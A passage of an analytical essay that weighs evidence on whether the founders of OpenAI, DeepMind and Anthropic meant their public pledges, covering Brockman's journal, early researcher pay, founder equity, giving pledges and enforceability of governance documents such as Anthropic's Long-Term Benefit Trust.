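Brockman's entry for 6 November mattered most in the lawsuit. Musk was by then urging the others to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and they were preparing to meet him. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that their "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight if they did convert, in which Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't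 honest with him". After the meeting he added that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to steal the nonprofit from Musk and convert without him. Some days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit.

OpenAI published more of the entry in January 2026. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman wrote that they should instead tell Musk they had concerns and wanted to "see the fundraising landscape". Sutskever had some preference for a B-corp but could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman cared most that the other two were motivated, and if the nonprofit wouldn't make them happy, he said, "let's figure out the b-corp". Brockman ended the entry by ranking a B-corp with suitable controls first, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something of their own.

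OpenAI wrote that "no one ever lied to Elon" and argues that "committed" referred to Musk's conditions. The founders thought it would be deceptive to accept those conditions and later create a for-profit without his approval, so they declined.

OpenAI is right about the most notorious line. Musk's filing offered it as a sign of concealment, but Brockman was deciding not to say something because it might turn out to be false, rather than working out how to say it convincingly, as a cynic would have.

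OpenAI's explanation works less well for the rest of the entry. It says the preference for a B-corp was no secret, because the founders had shared their thinking with Musk and his key staff. Yet Brockman expected that Musk would call them dishonest about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him", and that he would be right. Musk surely knew they liked the idea of a for-profit, since he had spent weeks negotiating one with them, so the phrase suggests they were hiding that they still wanted one without him. According to Brockman's notes, they told Musk that they wanted to get more results and raise money within the nonprofit, which was true but left out their first choice.

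All this concerns the assurances of 2017, not the founding pledge made almost two years earlier. But the journal also bears on the pledge. Brockman thought that converting "without him" would be wrong, which implies that he would have found it acceptable if Musk had agreed. He felt he owed it to Musk, the main donor, to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In the published extracts, he doesn't consider whether he also owed this to the staff, or to the public that OpenAI had promised to serve.

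In court, Brockman denied promising Musk that there would be no for-profit subsidiary. *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that he also denied ever committing to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. With $30 billion at stake, Brockman had an obvious reason to say so, but his journal supports him. Years before anyone sued, he wrote in it that he didn't want to say they were committed.

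### The "moral high ground"

In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public that would have raised $10 billion and involved a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI says Musk agreed to this in mid-January. On 21 January Altman warned him that members of the safety team had a lot of concerns, and said he would consult the whole staff. Ten days later Musk rejected the idea because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility. He told the others that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he might publicly reduce his association with them.

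Brockman replied that evening. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote. To keep it, he said, they must try their best to "remain a non-profit", because their fiduciary duty should be to humanity. He said they should also put more effort into safety, give governments advice they could trust, and be "perceived as" benefiting the research community.

Brockman's words "tool" and "perceived" support a sceptical reading. If nonprofit status was only a tool, we would expect OpenAI to modify it once a better one came along, and fourteen months later it announced the capped-profit company. But Brockman was trying to keep Musk, a donor who was close to leaving, and may have been borrowing his reasoning, since Musk had talked about the moral high ground in the September call. Brockman also wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy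 the world in a close race. Those remarks would be strange in a plan to improve the lab's image. At the trial, he still said that its nonprofit mission had given OpenAI the moral high ground over competitors, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

"Try our best" was a loose commitment. In the same email Brockman said that the people they had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite for investments", and he mentioned that Altman was working on a new way to raise money. On 25 March Zilis told Musk that under Altman's plan four or five large corporations would invest, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in. Altman was designing the capped-profit company six months after he had said he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. He was open about it with Musk and sent him draft terms in August 2018, but Musk did not reply.

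### The $1 billion

OpenAI announced at its launch that its funders had committed $1 billion. The number came from Musk, who told Brockman in November 2015 that they needed a much bigger figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

Brockman testified that the nonprofit received less than $150 million from donors, under 15% of the sum announced. Musk gave $38 million. To keep his word to Brockman, he would have had to provide at least another $850 million. The announcement said that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years, so a slow start would not have broken the pledge. But Musk stopped his quarterly donations in the lab's second year. According to Brockman's notes of their November 2017 meeting, Musk complained that people whose names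 were on the website hadn't contributed, and that he had expected to be "one piece" of the funding, not 70% of the cash. That complaint is hard to reconcile with an offer to cover whatever the others didn't provide.

Musk chose the figure for the impression it would make, as sceptics would predict. But he also privately assured Brockman that the money was real, which he had no need to do unless he wanted Brockman to rely on it, and he was rich enough to pay. His explanation in court was that he lost trust in the team, and that he had contributed his ideas and reputation as well as cash. He may have meant the offer when he made it, on the unspoken condition that he kept trusting the people he was funding. Recruits who read the announcement could not have known about that condition.

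The shortfall also matters to the argument over nonprofit status. The founders say they needed a for-profit because donations could not pay for the computers. That is plausible over the long run, given Sutskever's estimate of up to $10 billion. But in November 2017 Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million the following year, which the $1 billion would have covered more than six times over, had it existed.

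### What the founders told one another about the mission

The founders kept bringing up the mission among themselves, which they would have had little reason to do if they had invented it for recruits. In February 2016, Musk told Brockman to offer researchers more money and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In August 2017, Zilis reported to him that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. On the September call, Sutskever suggested that the mission was to build friendly AGI in order to minimise "ex risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.

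Although recruits weren't reading these messages, the founders had reasons to impress one another. Each needed the others' money, work or reputation, and in a negotiation, resisting someone's control sounds better when it is for humanity's sake than for one's own. Brockman's journal suggests that he had both motives. Musk's outburst about DeepMind is the hardest to dismiss as an attempt to impress, because he was the one paying and Brockman already agreed with him about the need to hire.

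In their private messages, the founders worried mainly about who would control AI and whether it would be safe, and rarely about publishing research. When they wrote about the nonprofit form, they usually discussed how it could help the project. In 2015 that meant aligning researchers' incentives, and in 2018 it meant holding the moral high ground.

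## What founders and early staff gave up: equity, control and pay

Writing an insincere private email is almost as easy as making an insincere public announcement, but a sacrifice is harder to fake. Still, giving something up is good evidence of sincerity only if it was valuable at the time, the person knew that, and they couldn't easily take it back.

Suppose Boris tells the engineer that he won't own any shares in the water-filter company. If the company is close to bankruptcy, he is giving up nothing. If he wrongly believes it is, he is giving up a lot, but the engineer learns nothing about his character. If he and Ana can issue him shares whenever they like, he has only postponed the decision. The engineer would have much better evidence of his character if he had given shares worth millions to a charity.

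### Giving up shares for good, or for now

An example with invented numbers shows how much the last condition matters. A hundred sincere founders and a hundred insincere ones each expect to own shares worth $10 million. Thirty of the sincere founders and five of the insincere ones permanently sign their shares over to a charity. The five insincere founders do so because they want something they can't buy with shares, such as their staff's trust. A recruit who knows only that a founder has given up his shares this way should put the chance that the founder is sincere at 86%, because 30 of the 35 founders who did so are sincere.

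If founders can decline the shares but ask for them later, they give up less by declining, so more of them do it, say 60 sincere founders and 40 insincere ones. A founder who declines then has a 60% chance of being sincere, not much higher than the recruit's initial estimate of 50%.

Some years later, the shares are worth $1 billion. Of the founders who originally declined them, 45 of the sincere ones and only 10 of the insincere ones still decline them.

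| What the founder does | Sincere founders | Insincere founders | Chance that he is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the shares away for good | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Declines them, but can ask later | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Still declines when they are worth $1 billion | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Declines at first, then takes them | 15 | 30 | 33% |

A reversible sacrifice can become good evidence of sincerity if the founder leaves it in place for years while the shares rise in value. Later taking the shares counts against a founder, though a third of those who do so in the example are sincere. Never making a sacrifice is weaker evidence against a founder. When founders can give up their shares only permanently, 70 of the sincere ones keep them, so a recruit who learns that a founder kept his shares should lower her estimate of the chance that he is sincere, but only to 42%.

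Founders can give up money without giving up control, or the reverse. Giving up money is evidence about their motives, while giving up control is evidence about whether they are willing to let other people stop them.

### Altman's missing equity

*Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) noted that virtually every chief executive gets a large number of shares from the first day. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2015 and had no shares, so Altman gave up no more than his co-founders did. His own sacrifice began when OpenAI created its for-profit company, in which Brockman received a stake and Altman did not. Altman had run Y Combinator, so he knew better than most people what early shares in a successful company can be worth.

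In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had considered giving Sam Altman a 7% stake, worth about $10 billion. According to Fortune (2024), Altman told staff there were no plans for a "giant equity stake" and said of any stake at all, "There are no current plans here". Investors valued OpenAI at $150 billion in that year's funding round. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that its valuation had reached $852 billion by the time of the trial in May 2026. At that valuation, 7% would be worth about $60 billion.

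Altman still had no direct equity in October 2026. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) recounts a Vanity Fair interview in which he said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He resembles the founders in the example who kept declining shares as the shares grew more valuable, which is fairly good evidence in his favour.

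But Altman had less need of the money than most founders. *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company* (Burleigh, 2025) put his fortune at $1.9 billion, which came from early investments in companies such as Uber, Airbnb and Reddit. OpenAI paid him $76,001 a year. He can also profit from OpenAI's growth without owning any of the company. At the trial, Musk's lawyers brought up OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman has a financial stake: the payments company Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Axios noted that he had chaired Helion's board until recently. If OpenAI places a large order with such a company, Altman's shares in it should rise in value.

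Altman's explanation for taking no equity has changed. In May 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. In 2026 he told Vanity Fair that he used to be very motivated by money but that there was no more "stuff" he wanted. Asked whether he did it for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. His lack of equity is decent evidence that he didn't start OpenAI to get rich, but since he gave up little by refusing money he didn't want, it is poor evidence that he was devoted to its mission.

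Sceptics can go further and argue that Altman refused shares to get something better. A chief executive without a stake can more easily persuade staff, donors and senators that he is working for humanity, and their trust helps him keep his job. Altman says that not having equity had the opposite effect. He called it a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think about the world that way, and he wishes he had just taken the stock. He may be right, and investors in particular like founders to own shares. But the sceptics' argument depends on what he expected when he refused the shares, and he could have expected to gain trust even if he ended up losing it.

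He had far less money at stake than Brockman did when he defended OpenAI's for-profit structure in court, which adds some weight to his defense.

### What OpenAI offered its first researchers

Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of an announcement warning researchers that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the pay figures, which weren't low for some people.

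OpenAI first offered each member of the founding team a salary of $175,000. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated them all, but that more money would be "a good signal" that OpenAI would take care of them. The next day OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000. In return, the lab, which had just made its public pledges, asked the researchers for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers".

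In February 2016 Brockman wrote to Musk for advice on pay. The founding team now had $275,000 each plus 0.25% of Y Combinator (YC) stock. Newer recruits got $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, which they could take as stock in YC or in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Brockman estimated that $125,000 equaled 0.12% of YC, after discounting the stock steeply because nobody could sell it for eight years. At that rate, each founding team member's stock was worth about $260,000 and their whole package about $535,000.

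He also listed what several researchers were earning or could earn elsewhere. The comparison below relies on his rough valuation of the YC stock.

| Researcher | Pay elsewhere | OpenAI package | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1,250,000 (verbal offer from Facebook) | $535,000 | −$715,000 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (Facebook) | $300,000 | −$500,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google) | $535,000 | −$230,000 |
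| John Schulman | $250,000 (offer from DeepMind) | $535,000 | +$285,000 |

Zaremba passed up more than half of what he might have earned. Schulman thought he could easily negotiate $300,000 from DeepMind, but he would still have earned more at OpenAI if the YC stock was worth close to Brockman's estimate. So only some of the founding team took a pay cut.

Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the size of the pay cut. Brockman asked Musk whether to hold firm and tell Tulloch to join "only if he's excited enough to take that kind of paycut". Holding firm would have been a sensible way to select for commitment, since anyone who mainly wanted money would have stayed at Facebook. Musk preferred to pay "whatever it takes". OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 put Sutskever's pay at about $1.9 million and Goodfellow's at more than $800,000. Sutskever later said he had turned down offers several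 times as large, so he may have given up a lot of money even though his pay was very high by most people's standards.

Zaremba's choice is evidence that he cared about something other than pay, whether that was the mission, his colleagues or freedom to choose his research. It is weaker evidence of what Altman and Musk intended, because it required no sacrifice from them. Low salaries saved them money, as the sceptical view predicts, and even an insincere founder would have been delighted to hire people like him.

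Still, the line between founders and staff was blurry at OpenAI. Sutskever, Zaremba and Schulman all count as co-founders, so what they gave up is direct evidence about part of the founding group. Recruits who talked with Altman and Brockman for weeks before joining could also judge their sincerity better than a reader of the website. The recruits' willingness to take less money is slight evidence that the two men seemed sincere to them, although persuasive people can seem sincere when they aren't.

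The researchers also gave up equity in OpenAI, which the table doesn't include. Their stock was in YC, so they would have had no share of the profits if they had invented AGI at OpenAI. Neither would the founders, who would normally own most of a company they had started. At the launch this may have been the largest sacrifice any of them made, but they could undo it by changing OpenAI's structure.

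### The stakes that came later

In 2017, within two years of OpenAI's founding, Brockman and Sutskever proposed a company in which each would hold 11% and Musk a bare majority, according to Local News Matters. The plan was not carried out. When OpenAI did create a for-profit company, it gave Brockman a stake now worth close to $30 billion. He agreed in court that he had put in no money to get it. Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI, disclosed a stake of about $7 billion at the trial.

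At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, Brockman's stake comes to about 3.5%, less than a third of the share he had proposed in 2017. He paid nothing for it. Founders of ordinary start-ups rarely pay much for their shares either, but Brockman had started a charity with other people's donations. He accepted in court that he owed fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, which required him to put its mission before his own interests, and Musk's lawyer argued that he had violated them by growing so rich. Brockman replied that the nonprofit's own stake was worth as much as $200 billion, making it one of the best-resourced charities in the world. That is a good defence of the outcome, but it doesn't show what he was prepared to give up in 2015.

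Brockman resembles the founders in the example who declined shares and later took them, but there is reason to judge him less harshly than the 33% in that example would imply. No shares were on offer when he helped start OpenAI, and the published messages from 2015 don't suggest that he expected any. The new company also used stock to pay its staff, so refusing it would have been unusual. However, his 2017 journal shows that he was already thinking about how to reach his first billion. His sacrifice was most likely genuine when he made it and lasted only until OpenAI had shares to give out.

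OpenAI's staff have also become wealthy. In *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, Fore (2026) called that figure the highest for any tech start-up in history. Their wealth now depends on the commercial success of what they build, which is the conflict of interest that Altman wanted to avoid in 2015. Leaving over a broken pledge would also cost them much more than it would have cost the first recruits.

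### What DeepMind's founders asked of Google

DeepMind's founders faced a different choice in 2014, because they were selling their own company to Google. Facebook had also been in talks to buy it. *'Respect'* (Sharma, 2024) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, later praised how Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had negotiated with Google. With two interested buyers, the founders could push for a higher price, better conditions, or some of each.

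Demis Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman seem to have put a good deal of effort into the conditions of DeepMind's sale to Google. The Times of India's *When Mustafa Suleyman used his ‘poker experience’ to negotiate price* reports that they asked how much Google would invest in their research instead of haggling over the valuation. Suleyman also wanted an independent oversight board of scientists, philosophers and respected public figures, with the final say over how Google deployed AI in society. He said "we have to plan for success", and that if they succeeded, they couldn't have Google's founders using AGI "for their own purposes".

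Suleyman had evidently asked himself the question that Brockman and Sutskever admitted neglecting three years later, which counts against the weak version of the sceptical view in DeepMind's case. He also made the demand to Google in private, where it could not impress recruits or the public. But this is his own account, given long after the sale, and it is hard to know how much money the founders gave up to get the board. If Google would have paid the same price without it, they gave up none.

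Self-interest could also easily explain the question about research budgets. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, described a man who knew that whoever could pay for AI would win. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) calls Google the parent company "that prints cash". An ambitious scientist with no interest in safety might have chosen Google for the same reason.

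Selling the company also left the founders with little power to enforce what they had asked for, and they spent years trying to win some of it back. In 2021 Google ended long-running talks and rejected DeepMind's request for more independence, according to The Verge Today, which drew on Parmy Olson's reporting in The Wall Street Journal. The founders had suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful AI. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* put the talks at two years. Google could refuse because it had bought DeepMind and was covering its large losses.

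A nonprofit structure wouldn't have cost the founders much, because Google had already bought their shares and the profits they proposed to give up were mostly Google's. They would also have gained power over their own lab, which people without any ideals might want, so the bid is weaker evidence than it first appears. But they pressed for it in private, and anyone who only wanted to be rich and independent could have asked for a spin-off with shares for themselves.

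Hassabis might have given stronger proof by resigning when the talks failed. But someone who sincerely feared careless AI could reasonably think he would do more good by staying, so his running DeepMind for years afterwards is weak evidence either way. His presence does seem to have mattered to staff. In August 2026, after a reshuffle, several engineers told Fortune (2026) they were worried that losing him meant the end of the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Whether or not Google is right, staff were relying partly on Hassabis for a protection that the founders had tried and failed to secure legally.

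### The Anthropic founders' giving pledge

In January 2026, Dario Amodei announced that he and his six co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. He was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion at the time (Fortune, 2026), so each was promising roughly $3 billion.

The promise has since become much more expensive to keep. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated that each founder owned about 1.4% of the company, or around 240 million shares. Anthropic sold shares at $83 when it went public in November. At that price, the seven have promised about $112 billion, or $16 billion each, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. It counts in their favour that they repeated the pledge in the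 share prospectus after most of this increase had happened.

The pledges are not enforceable, however. Canelakes (2026) found in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic described them to investors as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. Lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, so the investor wording doesn't suggest that anyone plans to back out. But it works like the warning that Scanlon thought could spare a speaker from the duty to perform, so a charity that hires staff in the hope of a gift can't say the founders led it to count on one.

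The founders still hold most of their shares, but this is weak evidence because a lock-up restricts them for up to a year after the flotation. Lichtenberg reports that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Amodei's name are already in donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by charities, and that Amodei no longer owns them. They were worth about $380 million at the flotation price, only a little over 2% of what he has promised. This is still better evidence than all the rest, because he can't take the shares back.

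Even a founder who fulfills the whole pledge will have about $4 billion left. Giving up $16 billion may therefore change a person's daily life less than Zaremba's decision to work for half of what Facebook would have paid. It is still an extraordinary amount to give away, and many billionaires don't. The founders' interest in charity also seems to predate their wealth. Pollard writes that Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, once shared a car with Amodei when both were doctoral students, and they spent the ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Kaplan told the story in 2025, when it was good for Anthropic's image, but there is no particular reason to doubt it.

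A larger problem is that the pledge covers what the founders will do with their money, not how they will run the company. Someone who plans to give away a fortune has as much reason to want a high share price as someone who plans to keep it, and may even feel better about chasing revenue. So the founders could be sincere about the pledge without it making Anthropic any more likely to accept a commercial loss for the sake of safety.

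Anthropic's own gift raises the same difficulty. The company put 846.8 million shares, 5% of its stock, into a new Public Benefit Fund. If the fund gave everything away, the founders, who own about a tenth of Anthropic, would bear about a tenth of the cost, or $7 billion at the flotation price. For now Anthropic owns the fund outright and has announced no timetable for distributing the money. About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a share-donation programme, in which the company adds up to three shares for every one they pledge. Their pledges are evidence about the employees themselves, as the early pay cuts were at OpenAI, though the matching makes it easier to be generous.

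### Giving away wealth and keeping control

Anthropic's founders have guarded their votes more carefully than their money. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no right to profits. Sataua (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that each founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes while holding at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the IPO. A founder could therefore give away the other 98% without losing that say. Amodei also votes the shares he has already donated, under an agreement with the funds that own them.

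This arrangement fits the objection that people may trade wealth for power. In Altman's case, the objection rests largely on guesswork about what he wanted, but Anthropic's founders separated money from votes in the company's structure.

The founders of Anthropic did give up some control. Founders with 50.1% of the votes in an ordinary company could choose its entire board, but Anthropic's founders share that choice with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Founders who cared only about power would probably not have created the Trust. But Mowshowitz expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely", and they could partly reverse this concession because they can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

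Keeping control is not evidence that founders are insincere. People who believe that AI could kill everyone, and that most of their rivals are careless, have a strong reason to keep strangers from taking over their lab. The same beliefs could make them reluctant to let anyone else decide what their pledges require. A founder in that position may sincerely promise to pause and still want to decide when to pause and when to change the promise.

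## What the documents said and who could enforce them

Suppose Ana doubts that she and Boris will be able to refuse a lucrative patent five years from now, and she wants someone else to stop them. A clause such as "we will avoid patents where appropriate" won't help, because nobody could show that they had broken it. She needs a specific condition, such as filing for a patent on any water filter, and an outside enforcer, such as the foundation that has a right to any patent the company gets. The text also has to be hard to amend, because the foundation's right offers little protection if she and Boris can easily rewrite the grant agreement.

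Founders' documents are good evidence of what they wanted only where the law gave them a choice. Anyone who sets up an American charity gets a state attorney general as an enforcer, whether they want one or not. A restriction the law didn't require, or an escape clause they chose to add, is better evidence of their intentions.

### Pledges that boards never approved

Another well-known pledge came from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. In August 2019 it published a statement in which 181 of them committed to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. To assess the pledge for *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked 173 of the companies to say who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said the board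 of directors had not approved it, and one said it had.

Chief executives normally take major policy changes to their boards, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that most signers didn't expect to treat anyone differently. The 125 companies that didn't reply may have been more careful to consult their boards. A chief executive who thought the company already served everyone well might also have seen nothing for the board to approve, but then signing committed the company to nothing new.

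Tallarita has since turned to AI labs. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with him what would make a safety commitment durable when it is "in stark tension with profit".

Board approval is too easy a test when a lab's founders sit on its board, because they can approve their own pledges. The three things Ana needs are harder to fake. The table applies these three tests to seven texts, each as it stood when a lab wrote or proposed it.

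| Text | Specific condition | Outside enforcer | Hard to amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's certificate (2015) | Yes on private gain, no on open source | Attorneys general, perhaps donors | Partly: the wording can change, but existing assets must stay charitable |
| Altman's proposed bylaw (2015) | Partly | None | No |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Partly | None | No |
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019) | Yes | None except the attorneys general | No |
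| Anthropic's certificate (2021) | No | Large stockholders | Partly |
| xAI's benefit status (2023) | No | Shareholders | No |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023) | Yes on who picks directors, no on what they must do | Long-standing stockholders | Yes, and increasingly so |

### OpenAI's texts, and xAI's

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation, which created it as a Delaware corporation, in the same week it announced its launch. In the certificate, it declared that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicated its property to charitable purposes. If it ever closed, any remaining assets would have to go to another charity. Its only statement on openness was that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

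The words "seek to" and "when applicable" make the promise about open source almost impossible to break. They fit the founders' private messages, in which Altman already expected exceptions to openness. The ban on private gain has no similar qualifiers, but this isn't strong evidence that the founders were devoted to the nonprofit form, because American tax law requires terms like these of any charity seeking tax exemption.

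The ban did have some effect. In February 2022 Altman told Microsoft about plans to restructure OpenAI. According to the court ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, published on FindLaw, one objective was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". A charity can lose its tax exemption if it serves private interests to more than an incidental degree, and a charity in charge of a fast-growing business constantly runs that risk. A little over six years after the founding, OpenAI's leaders found its charitable status inconvenient enough to consider a way around it, so the pledge did bind them to some extent.

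But the ban still allowed many changes. After OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. A charity may transfer its property if it gets fair value in return, and OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company and a claim on its profits. An enforcer has to judge whether that was fair value, since nothing in the certificate settles it.

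Altman proposed a bylaw requiring board approval for dangerous releases, which went further on safety than anything in the certificate. It is unclear whether OpenAI adopted it. The judge in *Musk v. Altman* did not mention the bylaw when she summarised the founding papers, although she quoted the founders' agreement that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Even if OpenAI adopted it, only the board could have enforced it, and boards can usually amend their own bylaws. Altman also planned to mention the bylaw in employment contracts, which might have given staff better grounds for complaint.

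In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead, and wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That condition is specific enough that an outsider could at least argue about whether a rival had met it. But OpenAI would also have to judge the rival "value-aligned", a term it did not define, and it named nobody else who could make the judgement.

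When OpenAI created the for-profit company, it said that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter ahead of their own financial stakes. Because of that agreement, an investor who sued over lost profits would have had a weak case if OpenAI had stopped work to help a rival, but no one would have had a clear right to make OpenAI stop.

The profit cap was the most precise pledge because it was a number, but it was very high. According to FindLaw, investors and staff could receive "north of $250 billion" between them before the nonprofit got a share of what was left. Microsoft could earn up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it promised in 2019, and up to $12 billion on the $2 billion it added in 2021. For the $10 billion it added in 2023, the cap started at $60 billion and was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. If those increases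 compounded, the cap would double in about four years and pass $370 billion after ten.

Musk called the cap "illusory". That seems too strong for the 2019 version, but it is a reasonable description of a cap that rises by 20% every year.

The cap was also weak because neither the investors nor the nonprofit's board would defend it. Investors had no reason to object to raising it. The nonprofit stood to lose its claim to returns above the cap, but its board also controlled the company that needed the investors' money. However, that claim was a charitable asset, so the attorneys general could question any deal in which the nonprofit gave it up.

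Musk's own lab, xAI, was no better protected. It was a benefit corporation, a type of company that states a general public purpose. Directors and shareholders can usually sue over that purpose, but the public can't, and the shareholders can vote to give up the status. Musk controlled xAI, so hardly anyone could have defended its public purpose against him. The company dropped the status at least three months before he filed his federal lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its original form.

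### Who can sue over Anthropic's purpose

Anthropic's certificate commits it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, a purpose too vague to rule out much. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with enough stock can sue the directors for failing to give that purpose due weight.

To sue over a private company's mission, shareholders need to own 2% of its shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. When Anthropic went public at $83 a share, 2% of it was worth roughly $28 billion, but shareholders needed only $2 million worth, or about 24,100 shares. The listing therefore cut the cost of qualifying by a factor of about 14,000, and a charity worried about the mission could now buy enough shares to sue.

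A lawsuit to enforce the company's stated purpose would probably lose. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. A decision to release a risky model would often pass that test, especially if the directors had recorded their reasons. The purpose can also change, as the two versions Willison quotes show.

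### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Founders who want an enforcer that owners can't remove have a precedent. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to look after the brand's social mission. After Ben & Jerry's said in 2021 that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the directors "couldn't easily be removed", however much damage they did. He considered the arrangement ill-advised, but it shows that founders can obtain terms that cost an owner a lot of money.

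Anthropic's Trust has milder powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the Trust's lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the trustees elect directors through a special class of shares, Class T. At first they could elect one of five directors. They would gain a second seat and then a third, giving them a majority, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. They can also ask the company for information, although it may refuse in order to protect customers' confidences or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

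The company has to warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on LessWrong, gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees' directors could then try to prevent it. But the trustees can't give orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's prospectus denied them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board had to consult them about changes but did not need their consent.

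The Trust specifies who chooses most of the directors but is vague about what those directors must do. Kevin Frazier, interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Four of the five seats had occupants in October 2026, Lichtenberg reports:

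- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose arrival that month Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported

None of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its trustees may be better at dismissing a reckless chief executive than at noticing that a model is dangerous.

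The trustees' duties are also hard to enforce. In most trusts, a beneficiary can sue trustees who neglect their duties. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of particular people, so it has no beneficiary who could sue. The agreement lets Anthropic enforce the Trust, along with groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. If the trustees became too friendly with Anthropic, the company and its investors would be the ones with a stated right to take them to court.

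### Three ways to change the Trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the Trust. The trustees and the stockholders can agree to it. The trustees and the directors can also agree to it, but only until the trustees gain the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders can impose it without the trustees' consent.

That supermajority rises over time, because Anthropic expected the need for commitment to grow as its technology became more powerful. This is good evidence that its founders wanted the Trust to last, since someone planning to escape from a promise would want escaping to get easier as the company became more valuable.

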